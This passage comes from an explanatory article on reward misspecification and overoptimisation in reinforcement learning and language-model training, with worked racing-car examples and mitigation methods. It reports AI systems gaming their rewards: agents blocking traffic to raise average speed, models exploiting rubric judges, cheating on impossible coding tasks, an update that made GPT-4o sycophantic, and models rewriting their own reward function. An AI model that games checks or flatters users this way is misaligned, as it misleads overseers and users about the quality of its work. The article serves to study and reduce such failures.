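The weight on clean driving only has to be above 1/3. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 doesn't change the final driver, but raising it just past 1/3 improves the search's result from 8 to 12, the best possible. A designer who tried 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 might reasonably conclude that the weight hardly matters.

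The direction of the mistake matters as well as its size. A weight of 5 on clean driving makes an angle of 34° with the goal, the same as a weight of 0.2. But with a weight of 5, the search first reaches the top edge at (2.8, 6), then moves right along it to (6, 6), and the goal rises throughout, reaching 12.

### The same geometry in reinforcement learning

Karwowski and colleagues show that reinforcement learning has this geometry whenever there is a finite number of states and actions. As in the proof by Skalse and colleagues, a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The list of these discounted frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure,

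$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

and the expected return is

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, which is a polygon generalized to any number of dimensions. Its corners come from policies that never choose at random. A task with 2 states and 2 actions gives a flat shape with at most 4 corners, like the region of racing drivers. A task with 10 states and 3 actions gives a 20-dimensional shape with up to 59,049 corners. If distance and clean driving are each a sum of rewards over a run, the region in the example is a two-dimensional projection of such a shape.

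Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two reward functions by the angle between them, after removing any part that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping. An angle of zero means they rank all policies identically. If the angle is less than 90° and the search starts away from the boundary, steepest ascent on the proxy always raises the goal at first. This is why a reasonable proxy nearly always helps early on.

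When the search reaches a boundary, it can no longer move in the direction of the proxy, so it follows the boundary in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. The goal may then rise or fall. It can fall only if the angle between the proxy and the goal is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the boundary. In the racing example with a weight of 0.2, those angles are 34° and 7°, and the goal falls. With a weight of 0.4, the angles are 23° and 3°, which also meets the condition, but the goal rises because the proxy and the goal lie on the same side of the perpendicular.

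In a region with many dimensions, the search reaches one boundary after another, and each time it changes direction, the goal may start to fall. This risk tends to grow as the search continues, because each unit of movement improves the proxy less and less. In the racing example, the gain per unit drops from 1.02 inside the region to 0.13 along the edge. Karwowski and colleagues base an early-stopping rule on this slowdown.

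The explanation assumes that the search roughly follows steepest ascent. Because most training methods also follow gradients, Karwowski and colleagues expect them to do this, but don't prove it. A neural network changes its behaviour in many states at once, so its path through the frequencies could be quite different.

### How often does the goal fall?

To find out how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small tasks. Some were grids that an agent had to cross, including versions with a cliff the agent could slip off. Others were branching trees, and just over a third were environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. The tasks also varied in how heavily they discounted later rewards and in how many states had zero reward.

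For each task they drew two random reward functions, $R_0$ and $R_1$. They treated $R_0$ as the goal and made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions:

$$R_t = (1-t)\,R_0 + t\,R_1.$$

A small $t$ gives a proxy close to the goal. In large tasks, two random reward functions are usually almost at right angles, so the proxies ranged from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated.

The experiments varied optimisation pressure by controlling how random the policy was, from completely random behaviour to the best policy for the proxy. One method added a reward for acting unpredictably, and the other chose each action with a probability that depended on how good it was. Both gave much the same results. Each of the 30,400 data points, half from each method, covered one proxy over the whole range of pressure. In 19.3% of them, performance on the intended goal rose and then fell.

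Karwowski and colleagues call the effect "pervasive" in a section heading but "common (albeit not universal)" in the text below it. The second description better fits a share of 19.3%. The effect did appear in every type of task, with both methods, but the share depends on which tasks and proxies they chose. It would have been lower with more proxies close to the goal and higher with more distant ones.

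The figure doesn't estimate how often real reward functions go wrong, because designers don't produce proxies by adding random numbers to the true reward. Someone who measures distance and forgets about collisions has made a systematic mistake, and the search may gain a lot by exploiting it. But a competent designer may avoid most of the proxies in the sample that are far from the true reward. The other 80.7% of proxies weren't necessarily good, since the figure leaves out cases where the goal rises a little and then levels off far below its best value.

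The share also counts a tiny fall the same as a large one. To measure size, Karwowski and colleagues put the goal on a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, and subtract its final value from its peak. On this scale, the fall in the racing example, from 10 to 8 out of 12, is 0.17. Average falls were much smaller in a follow-up experiment with random environments, where the fitted line gives about 0.03 for proxies at right angles to the goal and less for closer ones. The angle explained only 8% of the variation in the size of the fall, which is expected if the positions of the boundaries matter too.

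Falls were also slightly smaller when the agent discounted later rewards more heavily, and the number of states made no clear difference. The peak tended to come at higher optimisation pressure when the proxy was closer to the goal. A designer with a fairly good proxy may therefore train for a long time before performance on the intended goal starts to fall.

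## What has been measured in trained systems, including language models?

Karwowski and colleagues tested random proxies, while Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*) wrote nine wrong reward functions that a designer might plausibly choose. They trained agents on these functions in four simulators, then scored the agents on the reward that the researchers treated as true.

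### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

The simulators covered motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari shooting game Riverraid. The main comparison kept each proxy fixed and varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table uses the three kinds of error described earlier: wrong weights, wrong concept (an ontological error) and too narrow a scope.

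| Simulator | Error | Proxy | Does the true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weight | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Concept | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weight | Too small a weight on health | No | No |
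| COVID | Concept | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight | Too small a weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Concept | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Concept | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and wrong concepts in three of four. This fits the earlier result that underweighting a term is usually better than omitting it, but nine cases is a small sample, and the researchers chose how wrong each proxy was.

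In the best-known case, cars join a motorway from a slip road. An agent controls the acceleration of some cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designer wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the motorway traffic could pass at full speed. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the stopped cars never arrived.

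This proxy is a form of raced distance, since average speed multiplied by the time and the number of cars is the total distance they cover. Suppose 21 cars have 1 km to travel. If the last one merges, they all drive at 20 m/s and take 50 seconds. If it waits, the other 20 drive at 25 m/s and take 40 seconds, and the average speed rises to 23.8 m/s even with one car stopped. But once the last car has waited ten minutes, the average commute for all 21 has already reached 67 seconds. The average commute keeps rising without limit as that car waits, although a stopped car lowers the average speed by only 1/21.

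The switch from merging to blocking came suddenly as the networks grew, so a designer who tried slightly smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could detect the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent of moderate skill. In one traffic simulation, a detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time. In the COVID simulation, the same detector did so 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Every detector they tried scored below 60% in at least one test.

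Longer training also did harm in Riverraid, where the true reward rose and then fell when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. The table lists this proxy as harmless, so the count of five harmful proxies probably depends on which kind of optimisation pressure one increases.

Whether a proxy has displaced the goal also depends on what counts as the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient who worries about cost. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used too much insulin to save money. A patient with good insurance might prefer them. The blocked slip road is stronger evidence, because hardly anyone would call it good traffic control.

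### How far can one optimise against a reward model?

No formula can score a summary or a piece of advice, so developers of language models often use a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises a reward model's score too hard. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels and used them as the proxies.

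They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

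where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score changes as follows.

| Answers to choose from, $n$ | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

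The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to $d = 0$, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Few results on Goodhart effects include a successful prediction like this. The fall in the gold score also rules out independent normal errors as the only cause, since with those errors alone the score would have kept rising.

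Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiment didn't establish an explicit scaling law for the amount of data. The gold model was a language model, so the curves describe how one model's judgements diverge from another's, not from people's.

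*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model, in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact equation.

Reward models still make systematic mistakes. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the models. On average, each model scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. For one type of exploit, one model did so in only 21% of pairs. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones on most types.

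### Do more capable systems exploit their rewards more?

Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often did worse on the true reward. Gao and colleagues didn't find this when they compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

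Later results are also mixed on whether more capable models hack rewards more. In one training environment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the rate of reward hacking rose from 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. *SpecBench* (2026) reports the opposite trend for coding agents. Nearly all the agents passed the tests they could see, but the stronger agents' scores dropped less on hidden tests of the same program. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking decreased with larger models and with a better reward, though 11.9% remained under the best combination of the two.

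These findings are compatible if hacking depends on how well honest behaviour scores. On the slip road, merging scores less than blocking, so a network that is good enough to discover blocking will use it. But a correct computer program passes every visible test, so a model that can write one gains nothing by cheating. Greater capability should then reduce hacking on tasks that the model can solve honestly, and increase it where the exploit scores higher than any honest solution.

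Two experiments support this account. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that hacking increased with task difficulty for most of the models and environments tested. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner two small language models went back to hacking. The second experiment is better evidence than a comparison between models, because only the reward available from correct answers changed.

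Comparisons between models from different developers are harder to interpret because they differ in much more than capability. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on ambiguous problems. It couldn't rule out that hacking was only moving to harder tasks. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer any general effect of size from such rates. It focuses more on a comparison within one family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited a benchmark's tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so 13.9%.

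### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chat models usually learn from several rewards at once. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT. The company first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Which signals OpenAI uses, and how it weights them, shapes the finished model.

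On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different way of using memory, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

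Changes that pass separate tests can still fail in combination. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.8 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 1.2 points with any one change and by 0.4 with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.4.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations that generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The test probably shared the bias of the new reward signal, because such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Some expert testers said that the model's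 behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the release and began a full rollback on the Monday.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It hasn't published the weights or an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Like the CoastRunners boat, this is a single incident, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

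### Which parts of a rubric get exploited?

Researchers can see more of what goes wrong when the reward comes from a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share met. Like the racing car's score, this is a weighted sum, but it may have dozens of terms.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and makes many mistakes, and in others it was the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models from different developers marked the same answers. The researchers then calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria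 that all three stronger models rejected.

With the weaker judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weaker judge in medicine. In a third of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In another fifth, the answer only mentioned the right topic.

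A better judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. The three stronger models preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that require an answer to contain something, and under 9% to criteria that check its accuracy or forbid something. Training raised the share of content criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and prohibition criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became more complete but longer and less accurate. Even safety criteria can be easy to meet. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a stock disclaimer can satisfy a criterion that requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor.

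*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding the criteria together. The study used medical rubrics in training, then measured coverage (the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria written by doctors). When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

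Even before any training, the reward gave an incentive to name relevant items without analyzing them. Adding only an item's name to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
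| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups that also list disqualifying faults | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing the weights didn't help, but grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. An all-or-nothing group multiplies scores of zero or one, so doing well on one part can't make up for failing another, as with Floreano and Mondada's fitness function. Since no version came close to the untrained model's appropriateness, adding the criteria together explains only part of the fall. The rest is consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because the original criteria didn't penalize unrequested advice.

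In a repeat of the training with the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps, so a designer would have had little time to notice a problem. By subject, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in writing.

Language models assigned all these scores, and such judges can disagree widely. Without a rubric, two judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs, and its science answers in 1% and 90%. The medical result is therefore much more reliable than the scientific one.

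### How do researchers detect it?

Researchers usually check the training judge against a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, on questions of a kind not used in training, and records how far the training judge overrates the answers. This shows that a gap exists but may not show which flaw in the training judge caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave judges known biases. They could then tell when a model began to exploit a bias, and test whether an automated agent could find that moment from the training logs.

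Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign of when to stop training that requires no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable the model found those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the scores from the stronger models peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. This method can't detect faults in the rubric because it measures only how well the model has learned it.

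### What changes when each reward is normalised separately?

A common training method, GRPO, compares the answers in a group. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program calculates each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Here $r$ is the answer's total reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's total rewards. With several rewards, developers usually add them first and then apply this formula. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that adding them first discards information. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or both.

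Their method, GDPO, applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. The advantages in the second case become −1.41 and +1.41, so earning both rewards counts for more. A further step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts. Separate normalisation also stops a reward from dominating just because it varies more. *Two is better than one* (2026) changed only the order of normalising and adding, and found that a small model's best accuracy on school mathematics problems was 73.0% with separate normalisation and 69.4% with the rewards added first. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that training on either of two rewards alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both.

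The method also removes any fixed rate of exchange between terms, even one the designer chose carefully. Suppose one driver covers 12,010 m with one collision and another covers 12,000 m with none. Under the original race score, the second driver wins by 190 points. If the program normalises distance and collisions separately and weights them equally, each driver gets +0.71 on one term and −0.71 on the other, so they tie. An extra 10 m offsets a collision in this group, but if the drivers had differed by 2,000 m, offsetting the collision would have taken all 2,000 m.

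Normalisation also does not stop a model from learning to earn the easier reward first. Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the smallest model, the length reward reached nearly its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets.

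| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

All three models became much more concise, but none became more accurate on this test. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the designer values short answers. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. Across the five tests and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons but was more accurate in only 10, with one tie.

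For the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length to three-quarters or half of its original value changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only lowering it to a quarter made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to short answers that were also correct worked better. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above that of the untrained model, and 12.3% of its answers were too long.

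### What do system cards measure?

Developers also test finished models for reward hacking and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers reward hacking in its alignment assessment. One kind of test uses tasks with no legitimate solution, so a model can appear to succeed only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates of reward hacking on such tasks.

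| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, with an instruction not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less often in all four conditions. The instruction usually reduced hacking, though Opus 4.6 hacked more with it on the computer-use tasks. These rates don't estimate how often the models hack in ordinary work, because an impossible task can't be completed honestly. The developer also runs the tests itself, and Anthropic (2025) had to correct its figures for one set of impossible tasks in the system card for Claude 4.

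There is less evidence on whether a model that learns to exploit one reward will go on to tamper with others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to exploit. In new tasks, the models sometimes rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it. The review rates this experiment and a 2025 study of reasoning models as a weak positive signal, and notes that Denison and colleagues' sequence of training tasks may not arise naturally.

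## What can a designer do about it, and how well does it work?

If a car gains distance but races badly, its designer can change how the terms combine, how strongly the search optimizes the total, how the agent interprets the score, or how the score is written. Two steps that take little effort come first. The designer can run the eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose, which find some faults by arithmetic alone, and can use potential-based shaping to add guidance without rewarding loops.

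### Limits instead of penalties

A constraint stops extra distance from making up for collisions. The designer could maximize distance only among drivers that average at most one collision and two seconds off the track per race. Driver B, with six collisions and 20 seconds off the track, breaks both limits, so its extra 2,000 m don't help it.

A training program can't simply discard every driver that breaks a limit, because all beginners do. The usual method gives each limit its own weight, a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, and adjusts it during training. With only the collision limit, the program looks for

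$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; D(\pi) - \mu\,[C(\pi) - 1],$$

where $D$ is the policy's average distance and $C$ its average number of collisions. While the car collides more than once a race, the program raises $\mu$, so careful driving becomes worth more. Once the car is within the limit, $\mu$ falls again. The designer picks the limit, and the program works out what penalty enforces it.

Limits can also stop a program from raising a useful measure too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote, and the other, the intent score, records whether the new line does the same job, such as asking a question. They used an evaluation score, the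 average of six other measures of wording and variety, in place of human ratings.

Researchers first trained the model on two rewards, one at a time. Each time, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward's value when the score peaks its proxy point. Then they plotted the evaluation score against both rewards together and fitted a surface to the data. The reward values at the surface's highest point differed from the two separate proxy points.

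A designer who finds the best value of each reward separately can push both too far. Suppose quality is $6x + 6y - x^2 - y^2 - xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two rewards. Quality peaks at $x = 3$ if $y$ stays at 0, and at $y = 3$ if $x$ stays at 0. But raising both to 3 gives a quality of only 9, while raising both to 2 gives 12.

Moskovitz and colleagues used the joint proxy point as a pair of thresholds and compared several ways of training.

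| What the program maximises | Conditions | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum of the rewards | Stay near the original model | Below the best two |
| Closeness of both rewards to their proxy points, with fixed weights | None | Below the best two |
| Fixed weighted sum of the rewards | Neither reward above its proxy point; stay near the original model | Below the best two |
| Closeness to the original model | Both rewards at or above their proxy points | Among the best two |
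| Closeness to the original model | Both rewards exactly at their proxy points | Slightly the best at the end |

The two successful methods reverse the usual arrangement by treating the rewards as targets and, once these are reached, keeping the model as close as possible to the original. The version that allowed rewards above the target drifted past the intended proxy point, which may explain why it performed slightly worse than the other.

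Setting both thresholds 10% too high or 10% too low gave worse results. With low thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. The joint thresholds worked better than the separate ones. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the method with exact targets also held up better than the fixed weighted sum, whose weights suited the original training time.

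Finding the thresholds takes several training runs. To save computation, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run twice the normal length. It did well, but it had to start from thresholds near the original model's scores. Otherwise it proposed pairs of thresholds that the model couldn't reach. In one run it settled on a local peak and missed a higher one.

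These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and one set of conversations. The researchers chose an evaluation score that would produce a Goodhart effect, so its rise and fall doesn't show how common such effects are. They also fitted the thresholds to this score, which they later used to compare the methods. The comparison is still fair because the fixed weights also had ten tuning runs on that score. Nobody checked whether people preferred the resulting conversations. A further test added a third reward, BLEU, which was already part of the evaluation score.

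*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later tested a simpler version of the method as a baseline. It used a single reward model, measured the proxy point several times and kept the most conservative value. Judging by the experiment with thresholds 10% too low, that choice probably reduces quality somewhat. *PIRA* (2025) similarly argues that methods that keep a model close to behaviour people prefer often leave some of its capacity to learn unused. *PIRA* proposes a rival method, so its comparison may be biased.

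### Does a limit avoid the trade-off?

Choosing a limit still sets a trade-off between the terms, but indirectly. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that, for language models trained with a KL penalty, the best policy under a set of limits is also the best policy for a weighted sum, with the final multipliers as the weights. A stricter collision limit therefore acts like a larger collision penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints simply shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. That is true, but a limit can be easier to choose than a weight. A race organiser may have a firm view on how many collisions are acceptable but no idea how many extra metres should offset one.

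A limit on an average also leaves a loophole. The earlier drivers had these marks for pace and clean driving: reckless (10, 0), timid (0, 10) and balanced (4, 4). If the designer asks for as much pace as possible with an average of at least 4 for clean driving, the program can drive recklessly in 60% of races and timidly in the rest. It then averages 6 for pace and 4 for clean driving, so it scores higher than the balanced driver for pace and the same for clean driving. A designer who wants every race to be clean has to apply the limit to each race.

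Some methods begin with a constrained problem but end up using ordinary penalties. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its reward from a problem with two side conditions but keeps the multipliers fixed throughout training. The paper acknowledges that it therefore doesn't solve a constrained problem. A designer who copies this approach gets a weighted sum and has to justify the weights.

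### Ranked objectives and soft minimums

A stricter alternative is to rank the objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that maximise the most important reward first, then the second among the policies that maximise the first, and so on. Its example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which no amount of obedience makes up for harming a person.

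If the designer ranks drivers by collisions first and distance second, driver A beats driver B, as intended. But a parked car has no collisions, so it would beat even an excellent driver who has one in a million kilometres, regardless of distance. The designer can avoid this with a threshold, for instance by treating all drivers with less than one collision per 1,000 km as equally safe and ranking them by distance.

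Thresholds make ranked objectives more practical but harder to learn. The 2022 paper proves that its own algorithms converge. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) nevertheless describe the few earlier approaches as rules of thumb without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning relies on, doesn't apply to them. They add that agents trained this way sometimes failed to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they demonstrate on benchmark problems.

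A soft minimum lies between a ranking and a sum. Benjamin Smith, Robert Klassert and Roland Pihlakas proposed one in 2022 for risk-averse decisions with several objectives. A simple version for marks $x$ and $y$ is

$$S = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{e^{-kx} + e^{-ky}}{2}.$$

$S$ is close to the smaller of the two marks when $k$ is large, and close to their average when $k$ is small. The table shows the mark for clean driving that a driver with 10 for pace needs to beat a balanced driver at (4, 4).

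| $k$ | Clean-driving mark needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3.9 |

Unlike a plain minimum, the rule with $k = 1$ ranks a driver at (10, 3.9) above the balanced one. It still ranks a driver at (10, 2) below the balanced one. Like any rule based on a minimum, it needs marks on a common scale, and the designer also has to choose $k$.

The same idea works when a designer has several estimates of one quantity. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, extended Gao and colleagues' experiment by training several reward models and optimising a cautious combination of their scores. In best-of-$n$ sampling, this practically eliminated the fall in quality and improved performance by up to 70%, whether or not a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, it always reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty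 prevented it without reducing performance. *PIRA* describes the protection from such ensembles as only partial. A cautious combination can't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as a bias towards long answers.

### Should the objectives stay separate?

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue on principle for keeping objectives separate. They were replying to a paper by David Silver and colleagues, which claimed that maximising reward is enough to explain all intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues contend that a single number can't account for some aspects of biological and artificial intelligence, and that even where it can produce intelligent behaviour, building general AI on it carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical conduct. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the practical argument that separate rewards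 may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to specify with one number.

The racing examples support part of this argument, since no weighted sum could select the balanced driver. But keeping the objectives separate doesn't settle whether driver A or B is better, because A has fewer collisions and B covers more distance. Choosing between them still requires a weight, a threshold, a ranking or the number $k$. Separation lets the designer make that choice after seeing the trade-offs, and revise it later. It may also be possible to learn the choice from other people, which is the aim of *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

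### Stopping before the goal falls

If the goal rises and then falls, the designer can leave the score as it is and stop early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for doing so from the geometry described earlier. The designer supplies an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the intended goal. The program tracks how much the proxy gains for each unit of change in the policy's discounted frequencies $\eta$, and stops as soon as

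$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert.$$

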